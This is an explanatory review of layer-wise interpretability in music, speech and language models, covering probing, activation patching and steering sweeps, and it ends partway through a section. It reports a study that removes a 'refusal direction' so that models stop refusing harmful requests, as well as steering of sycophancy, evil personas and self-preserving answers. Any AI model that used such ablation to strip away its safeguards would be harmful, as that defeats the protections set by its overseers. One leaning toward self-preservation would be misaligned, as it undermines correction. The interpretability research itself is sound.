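# Middle layers and high-level concepts in audio generation models, compared with language models

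## What does it mean for a layer to carry a concept?

A deep neural network that generates text, music or speech is a stack of similar processing blocks called layers. Data enter at the first layer, pass through the rest in order and leave the last one as a prediction. Between layers, the data are long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers vary in regular ways with properties that people have names for, such as the sentiment of a sentence, the tempo of a song or the anger in a voice. Researchers call these properties high-level concepts because they describe a whole passage rather than one word or one instant of sound. Researchers found, first in language models and since 2024 also in models that generate music and speech, that these concepts are often easiest to access in the intermediate layers.

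Someone who writes that layer 12 carries tempo may mean that a simple classifier can read the tempo from the numbers at that layer. They may also mean that swapping those numbers for others changes the tempo of the music, or that pushing them in a fixed direction makes the music faster. Each claim needs its own experiment, and a layer can pass one test and fail another.

### Layers and the residual stream

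Most of the models in question are transformers, a network design that treats its input as a sequence of positions. At each position the network keeps one vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the small version of the music generator MusicGen and 2,048 in the large version. A layer takes these vectors as input, computes an update and adds the update to what was already there:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

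Here h(l) is the vector that arrives at layer l, f is the computation inside the layer, and h(l+1) is the vector passed to the next layer. A layer's activation at a position is the vector it produces there. The update has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each position separately. Joe, M R and colleagues (2025) therefore write the update as two successive additions in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*.

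The running vector is usually called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, that it is the original input vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what is there.

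A concept present at layer 15 may have entered the sum at layer 4 and stayed, so its presence at layer 15 is no evidence that layer 15 computed it. The vectors at neighbouring layers also differ by only one update and share the same coordinates, so a direction from one depth can work at another. *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation* (Facchiano, Strano and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason a vector from a single layer of MusicGen could be added at every layer.

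### Three kinds of audio generator

MusicGen is the closest of the audio models to a language model. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023), from Meta AI, introduced it as a transformer that predicts codec tokens step by step. A codec called EnCodec cuts the sound into 50 frames per second. It turns every frame into four tokens, and a token can take any of 2,048 values. The first one gives a rough version of the frame, and each later token corrects the error left by the previous ones. A second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes 6,000 (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*). MusicGen predicts four tokens per step, with the finer tokens of each frame delayed by a step or more, so it needs about 1,500 steps for that clip instead of 6,000. The codec's decoder then turns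 the tokens into sound.

The text prompt takes a separate route. A pretrained text encoder, T5, turns it into a sequence of vectors, and every layer of MusicGen contains a cross-attention block through which those vectors affect the music. (One variant, MusicGen-Melody, places the prompt at the front of the token sequence instead.)

A single word can be enough to make a sentence angry, but a frame of codec tokens covers only about 20 milliseconds, and no sound that short has a genre or a tempo. Experimenters therefore often average over time. In *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*, Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) averaged MusicGen's activations over four-second clips (200 frames). Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) did something similar in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, with clips mostly about ten seconds long.

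Diffusion models work on the whole excerpt at once. An autoencoder first compresses a recording into a shorter sequence of vectors, z₀. During training the programmer mixes this with random noise ε in varying proportions,

zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make new music, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes away a little of the predicted noise at each step. Every step is a full pass through all the layers, so a given layer acts on the same stretch of music many times. Flow matching is a close relative: the network learns the velocity that leads from noise to clean sound, which on a straight path is z₀ − ε, and the sampler follows it in small steps.

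In these models, too, the prompt enters by cross-attention. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, write the block's output as

softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V W

The queries Q come from the sound, while the keys K and the values V come from the prompt. For each time frame the block compares the frame's query with the key of every token in the prompt. The softmax turns these matches into weights that sum to one, and the frame receives the correspondingly weighted average of the values. A learned matrix W converts the result into the coordinates of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there. (The number d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the matches in a workable range.)

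Recent speech synthesisers combine the two designs. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, study two such systems, CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2, whose stages run as follows:

speech tokens = speech language model(text, reference)
spectrogram = flow-matching model(speech tokens, reference)
waveform = vocoder(spectrogram)

The reference is a recording or description of the desired emotion, and the spectrogram is a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Anyone asking which layer of such a system carries anger must first ask which of the two networks does. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a comparable division in music, where a language model plans a song in coarse tokens and a diffusion or flow model renders it.

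### Probing: can a property be read from the layer?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Joe and colleagues, for example, took 900 ten-second clips each of rock, classical, electronic and jazz music, ran them through MusicGen-Small and recorded the residual stream at every layer. At each layer they then fitted a linear probe,

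ŷ = Wᵀh + b

which multiplies every number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If such a probe can name the genre of clips that were absent from its training data, then information about genre is present at that layer, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Repeating the exercise layer by layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and many statements about "where" a concept sits rest on the peak of such a curve.

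The method is older than its use on music, and Belinkov (2021) reviews its well-known weaknesses for language models in *Probing Classifiers*. One weakness, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains, is that a large probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its high accuracy reflects the probe rather than the network. A linear probe reduces this risk, but its results still need a comparison. Wei and colleagues trained probes for seven kinds of music-theory material, including chords, scales and tempos, on both MusicGen and conventional acoustic features that involve no trained generator. The conventional features reached an average score of 0.936, compared with 0.950 for MusicGen-Small and 0.929 for MusicGen-Large, so a score above 0.9 on this material is weak evidence of what the generator has learned.

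Even a better probe cannot show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. The residual stream keeps whatever no layer has cancelled, so a probe can find tempo at a layer even if nothing after that layer depends on tempo.

### Patching: do the layer's activations affect the output?

Activation patching addresses this gap by intervening. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the activation at one place with the saved one, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the activation was enough to bring about the other answer in that context. *PatchLens* (2026) presents the test to non-experts in the same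 way. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the swap tests only the effect of changing the landmark and gives no information about the parts of the network that handle English.

A music generator has no single answer to compare. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore score the finished audio. They generate music from a prompt that asks for, say, a male voice and save the keys and values of each cross-attention layer. Next they generate from a prompt that asks for a female voice, but insert the saved keys and values at one layer. The impact of that layer is

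I = (s_patched − s_none) / (s_all − s_none)

where s is the similarity between the audio and the name of the concept, with one layer patched, with none, or with all of them. To take invented numbers, if the similarity is 0.20 without a patch, 0.40 when every layer receives the male-voice prompt and 0.30 when only layer 7 does, then layer 7 has an impact of 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

Swapping activations between two runs can give different results depending on the direction of the swap. Suppose a concept appears in the output only if layers A and B both contribute to it. Copying A's activation from a run with the concept into a run without it then changes nothing, because B's contribution is still missing, but copying in the opposite direction removes the concept. If either layer is enough by itself, the first swap produces the concept and the second leaves it in place. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude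 that the first swap tests whether a component is sufficient and the second whether it is necessary, and that neither result implies the other.

Patching one site at a time also misses some joint effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for idealised networks in which the output depends on the patched sites through polynomial terms up to the third degree. With the simplest (affine) connections, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. This is a serious limit for studying layers that work together, because finding no effect at each layer separately does not rule out a joint effect.

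### Steering: does a chosen direction change the output?

Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. (Facchiano and colleagues have "activation patching" in their title, but their experiments are steering in this sense.) The simplest recipe is difference-in-means. Facchiano and colleagues had a language model write 100 prompts for fast music and 100 for slow music; both sets include an acoustic guitar tune, for instance, lively in one and calm in the other. They ran the prompts through MusicGen-Melody, recorded the activation at the token that closes each prompt, and averaged within each set. At every layer the steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

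v = mean of h over the fast prompts − mean of h over the slow prompts

During generation they add a multiple of it to the activation:

h′ = h + a v

The steering coefficient a sets the strength. A positive value pushes towards fast, a negative value towards slow.

An example with three numbers per activation shows what the averaging does. Let two fast prompts give (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), with mean (4, 1, 1), and two slow prompts give (1, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 2), with mean (2, 1, 2). Then

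v = (4, 1, 1) − (2, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −1)

The second number differs between the two slow prompts, perhaps because it follows the choice of instrument. Its average is the same in both sets, however, so steering leaves it alone. Now take a neutral prompt with h = (2, 3, 1) and a coefficient of 0.5:

h′ = (2, 3, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (3, 3, 0.5)

We can measure how far steering has moved the activation by multiplying each activation by v, number by number, and adding up the products. This gives 2 for the slow average, 7 for the fast average, 3 for the neutral prompt and 5.5 for the steered activation. A coefficient of 1 would bring the neutral prompt to 8, past the fast average, and a coefficient of 2 would bring it to 13, well outside the range of all four original prompts. Facchiano and colleagues similarly attribute the audible artefacts they got at high coefficients to activations leaving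 the range that the model was trained on.

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Joe and colleagues scale the vector to length one before adding it, then divide the sum by 1 + a. Wang and colleagues restore the activation to its original length after the addition. The vectors also come from different sources. Joe and colleagues use the weights of their linear probe, which detects the concept, as the direction for steering.

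A successful steering experiment proves that a direction can change the output, but not that the network uses this direction when it isn't being steered. Because a large enough push in any direction will change something, Singh and colleagues had listeners choose among the original clip, the steered clip, and a clip steered by a random vector of the same size. Listeners picked the properly steered clip as the match for the target sound in 66 of 100 trials and the random one in 17. Reports about the "best layer" for steering need a further check, because the term can refer to the layer where the experimenters computed the vector, the layer where they added it, or both.

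### Finding directions and scoring the sound

Three more tools come up often enough to need a short description.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. This is useful because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) notes. Singh and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on MusicGen and found directions for concepts they had not specified beforehand, including taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos.

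The CLAP score measures how well a sound fits a text description, using a model that places recordings and their descriptions close together in a shared vector space. Joe and colleagues suspect that its measure of genre partly reflects timbre, tempo and rhythm that happen to go with the genre, rather than the genre itself.

The Fréchet Audio Distance measures how much a set of generated clips differs from a set of reference recordings, using the mean and spread of each set's vectors in an audio encoder. A lower distance is better. The value depends on the encoder, the reference set and the number of clips, so Modrzejewski and colleagues warn against comparing figures from papers that differ in these.

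### Why a layer number is not enough

Wei and colleagues count 24 layers in MusicGen-Small, 48 in MusicGen-Medium and MusicGen-Large, and 72 in Jukebox, an older music generator. The relative depth of layer 12, which is its number divided by the total, is therefore one half in MusicGen-Small, one quarter in MusicGen-Large and one sixth in Jukebox.

| Layer | MusicGen-Small (24 layers) | MusicGen-Large (48 layers) | Jukebox (72 layers) |
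|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| 12 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 18 | 75% | 38% | 25% |
| 24 | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 36 | – | 75% | 50% |

For this reason, Singh and colleagues sampled both models at a quarter, a half and three quarters of their depth, using layers 6, 12 and 18 of the small model and layers 12, 24 and 36 of the large one. Others use "middle" more loosely. Staniszewski and colleagues use it for cross-attention layers 7 and 8 of the 24 in the diffusion model Ace-Step, which are 29% and 33% of the way through. Numbering layers from zero adds a smaller uncertainty, because it shifts a figure by one layer, or about four percentage points in a network of 24.

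## At what depth do language models represent and respond to high-level concepts?

Much of the early work on what individual layers contain studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most later language models predict the next word from the preceding ones alone. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes on BERT for eight kinds of linguistic label, including parts of speech, grammatical phrases, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same person or thing).

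Each probe received a weighted sum of the activations from all layers and learned the weights along with the task. The average layer number under these weights indicates how deep the useful information lies:

average layer = Σ l × s(l)

Here s(l) is the weight of layer l, and the weights sum to one. As a second measure, Tenney and colleagues gave the probes access to one more layer at a time and recorded how much each addition raised the score. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, with each task at about the same relative depth.

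The two measures gave different depths. In the 24-layer model, the score rose most in layers 1–7 (4–29% of depth), but the learned weights were largest in layers 9–20 (38–83%). Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while some kinds of semantic information were spread almost evenly across the network. The order holds only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. Deeper in the network, they identified it as the thing the player smoked, then relabelled it as an organisation, the team.

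*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) finds a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, with the most informative layers early in the second half of the network. The evidence is more tentative for models that predict the next word. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) only partly confirms the progression from grammar to meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) finds signs of early grammatical processing in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, but only hints of semantics in their late layers.

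### Which layer best summarises a text?

Most of BERT's labels belonged to single words or phrases, whereas a high-level concept describes a whole passage. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested passages. They used several kinds of language model:

- Pythia and Llama 3 are decoder models, which means transformers that predict each token from the earlier ones.
- Mamba also predicts from left to right, but it has no attention. It carries a running state along the text and updates it at every token.
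- BERT has access to the whole text at once. So do the LLM2Vec models, which are versions of Llama 3 retrained to use the text on both sides.

Skean and colleagues tested embeddings from each layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Ten tasks involve classification, such as naming the emotion in a message. Nine measure how similar two sentences are, six group texts by topic, four rank candidate texts and three detect pairs with the same meaning.

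In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that using the best layer instead of the last raised the average score from 64.7% to 66.8% in an LLM2Vec model with 8 billion parameters, from 49.8% to 53.3% in Pythia-410M and from 46.9% to 50.9% in Mamba-130M.

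Comparing the last layer with the best of all layers favours the latter, because the best layer is chosen after the scores are known. Pythia-410M has 24 layers. If all of them were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a layer other than the last would score highest in about 96% of tasks. The figure in the 2024 paper is 96.6%, so it is weak evidence on its own that earlier layers are better. Each layer's average score over all 32 tasks is better evidence, because chance differences between tasks largely cancel out. Skean and colleagues found particularly high averages at mid-depth. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they also support an advantage for intermediate layers.

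### Entropy, curvature and invariance

Skean and colleagues also measured the geometry of each layer. Their first measure, prompt entropy, describes how widely the activations of one text spread out. Let Z be a table with one row per token, each row being that token's activation. The matrix K = Z Zᵀ then holds the product of every pair of rows. Its eigenvalues λᵢ give the amount of variation along each of the main directions, and dividing them by their sum turns them into shares pᵢ. The entropy of order α is

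S_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

and as α approaches 1, the value used in most of the experiments, this becomes

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

For example, if a text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the eigenvalues of K are 1.6 and 0.4, their shares of the total are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. Two identical activations would give shares of 1 and 0 and an entropy of zero, while two perpendicular activations of equal length would give 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. Low entropy therefore means that a few directions account for most of the variation, which Skean and colleagues call compression. A related measure, dataset entropy, applies the same formula to the average activations of many texts to measure how far apart the layer places those texts.

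Curvature treats the activations of successive tokens, z₁, z₂ and so on, as points on a path. The step from one token to the next is

vₖ = zₖ₊₁ − zₖ

and the curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps:

C = average of arccos( vₖ₊₁ · vₖ / (|vₖ₊₁| |vₖ|) )

A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) is straight, so its curvature is zero. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the path turns 90 degrees. Skean and colleagues interpret high curvature as a sign of local features that change from token to token, and low curvature as a sign of ones that extend over longer stretches of text.

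Invariance is how little an embedding changes when the text is slightly damaged. The experimenters made distorted copies of each prompt by splitting words, altering characters and imitating typing errors, so that "quick brown fox" might become "quDUk b rown fox". They scored the layers in three ways. InfoNCE is a loss that is low when two copies of one text lie closer to each other than to copies of other texts. DiME compares correct pairs of copies with random pairs. LiDAR treats each text as its own class and compares the spread between classes with the spread within them.

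Pythia's entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip is deeper in larger models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It develops during training, as the middle layers keep changing while the earliest ones settle quickly. BERT's entropy stays high throughout. *Layer by Layer* is inconsistent about Mamba. Its text describes flat, even curves, while a figure caption groups Mamba with Pythia as a model whose intermediate layers change markedly. The 2024 paper found smaller changes in Mamba than in Pythia. Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers perform better in every architecture, including BERT, so this advantage does not seem to require a deep dip in entropy.

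Among five image models, the best-performing layer varied with the training task. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, had an entropy dip and its best accuracy at intermediate layers, while the four models trained on other tasks improved all the way to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prediction produces the dip, whatever the type of data. If so, MusicGen, which predicts codec tokens one step after another, would probably have a similar profile, but AIM was the only one of the five image models trained to predict step by step.

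The measures correlate closely with benchmark scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but some of the relationships run in an unexpected direction. Higher DiME and LiDAR values should mean more stable embeddings, yet layers with higher values scored lower on the tasks, and LiDAR was lowest in the middle layers. It is therefore doubtful that resistance to typing errors explains why the middle layers are useful. Low entropy is also ambiguous. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the dip in entropy to extreme activations at the first token, and a single very long vector is enough to give K one dominant eigenvalue.

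### Early steering sweeps

These results concern what a layer contains. To find out where a model responds to a concept, experimenters run a layer sweep, applying the same steering at one layer after another and comparing the effects. The best-known sweeps date from 2023 and 2024 and use models that are now several generations old.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They state that the middle layers work best, in line with earlier research. But when they tested a vector that makes GPT-2-XL write about weddings at different layers, it already worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 of 48 (13%) and weakened after that. At its peak, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. This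 test counted wedding-related words, so it may favour early layers, where a vector made from a word can still act much like that word in the prompt. Elsewhere, they usually searched only layers 6 to 24, which leaves out the second half of GPT-2-XL and the last quarter of the two 32-layer models they tested, OPT-6.7B and Llama 3 8B.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested steering at every layer for seven behaviours. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. They made two copies of each question, one ending with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. They averaged the difference in activations at that letter over many questions to get a vector, which they tested on 50 new questions per behaviour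 with coefficients of −1 and 1.

Steering had the largest effect at similar depths for all seven behaviours, at layer 13 of 32 (41%) in Llama 2 7B and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 (35–38%) in Llama 2 13B. The size of the effect varied much more between behaviours. At layer 13 of Llama 2 13B, steering coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 gave average probabilities of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 for answers that accept correction. The probabilities for flattering answers were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector did not make the model more sycophantic on this test.

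In the 7B model, Panickssery and colleagues also added the layer-13 vector at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17 (53% depth). Because the vector stayed the same, the drop must come from where they added it. They suggest that by this depth the model has already used the relevant information for further processing.

The sweep by Panickssery and colleagues has a weakness that recurs in later work. Vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so a coefficient of 1 does not steer the model equally strongly at every layer. They warn that a different layer might have performed best if they had tuned the coefficient for each layer.

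Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for refusal in 13 chat models. They took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and at each of the tokens that follow the instruction. To test a candidate, they removed it from every activation in the network:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

where r is the candidate direction scaled to length one. They kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal of harmful requests the most, as long as adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and removing it barely changed other answers. They also ruled out the last fifth of the layers. So close to the output, a direction might merely suppress the words with which a refusal begins, such as "I cannot".

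| Model family | Layer that supplied the refusal direction (relative depth) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 14 of 32 (44%); 13B: 26 of 40 (65%); 70B: 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 12 of 32 (38%); 70B: 25 of 80 (31%) |
| Gemma | 2B: 10 of 18 (56%); 7B: 14 of 28 (50%) |
| Yi | 6B: 20 of 32 (63%); 34B: 37 of 60 (62%) |
| Qwen | 1.8B: 15 of 24 (63%); 7B: 17 of 32 (53%); 14B: 23 of 40 (58%); 72B: 62 of 80 (78%) |

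The median depth is 56%, but depths range from about a quarter to more than three quarters of the network. Panickssery and colleagues also studied refusal, among other behaviours, in two of these models. For Llama 2 7B, they chose layer 13, close to the layer 14 chosen by Arditi and colleagues. For Llama 2 13B, they chose layers 14–15, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose layer 26. This gap may reflect different selection criteria, since Panickssery and colleagues looked for the layer where adding a vector changes answers most, while Arditi and colleagues looked for the layer that supplies the best direction to remove throughout the network.

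### Sweeps on newer models

Since 2025 much of this work has dealt with personality traits. To find a persona vector, an automated procedure takes a written description of a trait, such as "evil", and obtains the activations that go with that trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers compute a vector at each layer and keep the one with the strongest steering effect.

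*PERSONA* (2026) tested ten vectors, one for each end of five personality traits, at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The coefficient was always 1. Layer 20 (71%) had the highest average and was best for eight of the ten vectors. Because the paper tested only every fifth layer, the true peak could be several layers earlier or later. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) lists the layers used to steer evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, these are layer 20 for evil and sycophantic behaviour and layer 16 (57%) for hallucination.

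Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, allow tests of another kind of behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied three small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They generated 500 chains of thought and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which a model expressed uncertainty, tested an example, abandoned an approach or brought in outside knowledge. A full steering run at each layer would have been slow, so they estimated the effect of each vector u from the slope of the output with respect to the activation a:

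effect ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

Here L measures the change in the model's next-token predictions. Venhoff and colleagues scaled the vectors to the average length of the activations at their layer, which reduces the problem of steering more strongly at some layers than others. They ignored early layers whose vectors mostly reflected particular tokens, picked the layer with the highest remaining peak in L, and confirmed on 50 new tasks that steering at that layer changed the behaviour.

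*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering to counteract system prompts that told a model to be dishonest or dismissive. It compared layers in two larger models and found that the best positions differed substantially, so it recommends a new layer sweep for each model.

| Source | Model | Behaviour | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
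| Venhoff and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | four reasoning behaviours | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | four reasoning behaviours | 15–18 of 28 | 54–64% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | four reasoning behaviours | 24–29 of 48 | 50–60% |
| *PERSONA* | Qwen2.5-7B | personality traits | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | Llama-3.2-3B | evil, sycophancy, hallucination | 16 of 28 | 57% |
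| *Steer Like the LLM* | Llama-3.1-8B | evil, sycophancy, hallucination | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| *Steer Like the LLM* | Qwen2.5-7B | evil, sycophancy, hallucination | 16–20 of 28 | 57–71% |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama-3.3-70B | resisting dishonest or dismissive prompts | 23–32 of 80 | 29–40% |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Qwen3.6-27B | resisting dishonest or dismissive prompts | 32 of 64 | 50% |

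### How the best layer varies

Apart from the wedding vector, every layer reported so far for steering a topic, trait or behaviour lies between 26% and 78% of the way through the network. Some of this agreement comes from how the searches were designed. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers, and Venhoff and colleagues excluded early ones. Other experimenters use one fixed layer without searching. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied its vectors at layer 16 of Olmo-3-7B (50%) throughout. This raised the judged level of evil by up to 19.9 points, but testing a single layer cannot show that the middle works better than other depths.

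In each of the four papers in the two tables above that cover steering in both Llama and Qwen models, the layers tend to be deeper for Qwen. Using the same behaviours and procedure, Venhoff and colleagues found 38% for their Llama model and 50–64% for their two Qwen models. The refusal directions also follow this pattern, except in Llama 2 13B. Model size has no such consistent effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models have some of the shallowest best layers, at 26–40%, while Qwen 72B has the deepest refusal direction of all.

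Within one model, broad behaviours usually peak at similar depths, as the seven did in Llama 2 and the four reasoning behaviours did in the R1 models. The layers for instructions about form vary more. *Steer Like the LLM* also lists layers for instructions that a program can check. The layer for writing entirely in capitals is 12 of 26 (46%) in Gemma-2-2B but 29 of 32 (91%) in Mistral-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the layer for highlighting a set number of sections is 39 of 42 (93%), while the layer for bullet lists is 9 of 42 (21%). Many other instructions are listed at exactly half depth in all four models, which looks more like a default setting than a measured peak.

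How experimenters compute the vector also matters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ran full sweeps on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B with vectors from three sources. Vectors taken from the last token steered worst in open-ended writing. Some behaviours have no good layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the vector for survival instinct barely raised the score above its unsteered level at any depth. The corresponding vector in Llama 2 13B had raised the average probability of a self-preserving answer from 0.35 to 0.63, but that was on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick a letter.

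## Why might intermediate layers be the easiest to steer?

High-level concepts are easy to read from the middle layers, and steering also tends to work best there. These two findings may need different explanations, because a concept can stay readable in the residual stream at layers too late for steering to work.

### The ends of the network deal with tokens

The vector that enters the first layer encodes little more than the current token, and the vector that leaves the last layer is used to predict the next one. The layers in between can hold other information. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) developed this idea in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by deleting single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapping neighbouring ones, and comparing the predictions with the original ones. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. After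 other deletions and swaps, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy.

From this and further measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. In the first layers, attention concentrates on the preceding few tokens more than it does later, which lets the model join the pieces of a word or name.
2. Up to about the midpoint, the model builds features of the context but makes little progress towards a prediction.
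3. After the midpoint, it converts these features into candidates for the next token.
4. In the last few layers, it sharpens the prediction, partly by suppressing unsuitable tokens.

The evidence for a change at the midpoint comes from the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation straight into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. These probabilities stay far from the model's final prediction through the first half of the network, then begin to approach it. Units that raise the probability of particular tokens start to appear at about the same depth. They are most common about 85% of the way through the network, but units that lower probabilities outnumber them in the final layers.

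The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so the apparent lack of progress in early layers may partly be due to the method. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy. They also averaged over many tokens, so individual tokens may follow a different pattern.

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) found a similar division without using the logit lens. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same reasoning problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. Activations for translations of the same question became more alike over the early layers, stayed alike through the middle and diverged again at the end. Activations for different questions in the same language did the opposite. So in the middle layers, similarity depends more on a question's meaning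 than on its language.

MusicGen takes codec tokens as input and predicts codec tokens as output, so by this account its layers should divide in a similar way. The boundaries could fall at different layers, though, because every layer of MusicGen has access to the encoded prompt, whereas a language model has to assemble a topic from its tokens. Concepts named in the prompt might therefore be available in earlier layers than concepts that depend on the sound so far. A diffusion model doesn't predict a next token, but its input and output both describe the sound in detail, so abstract content should again be in the middle layers.

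Lad and colleagues cite earlier experiments on sentiment, truth and simple functions in which steering and patching worked best in the second stage. The stages explain this only if we also assume that changing a feature has little effect once the model has turned it into a prediction.

### Loss of surface detail

Middle layers may also be useful because they leave out some information. Skean and colleagues found that Pythia's middle activations vary along few directions, which fits this idea but does not show what information is lost. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for the lost information. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, which all have 32 layers.

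Two of the probes tested surface information: how many tokens a sentence has and whether it contains a certain word. Three others tested whether the sentence is well formed, whether it makes sense, and whether it puts two events in a plausible order. Accuracy on the surface tasks fell in the same layers where accuracy on the other three approached its maximum. Word detection partly recovered in later layers, probably because the model was preparing to output words.

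Losing detail could improve a difference-in-means vector. Suppose that an irrelevant feature, such as the choice of instrument, spreads the activations along some direction with standard deviation σ. With n independent prompts in each set, the two averages will still differ by chance along that direction, typically by

σ √(2/n)

which is 0.14σ for 100 prompts per set. A layer that halves σ halves this error. But this is a reason to compute the vector at that layer, not a reason to add it there.

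The middle layers of a music generator may have to keep more detail than those of a language model. MusicGen has to predict fine codec tokens as well as coarse ones, and attention in each layer has access to earlier frames only through the output of the layer below. If the middle layers dropped the details of the sound, later layers could not recover them from those frames.

### A peak in intrinsic dimension

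The layers that lose surface detail also have activations with a higher intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to locate a point on the shape where the activations lie. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for instance, occupies three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

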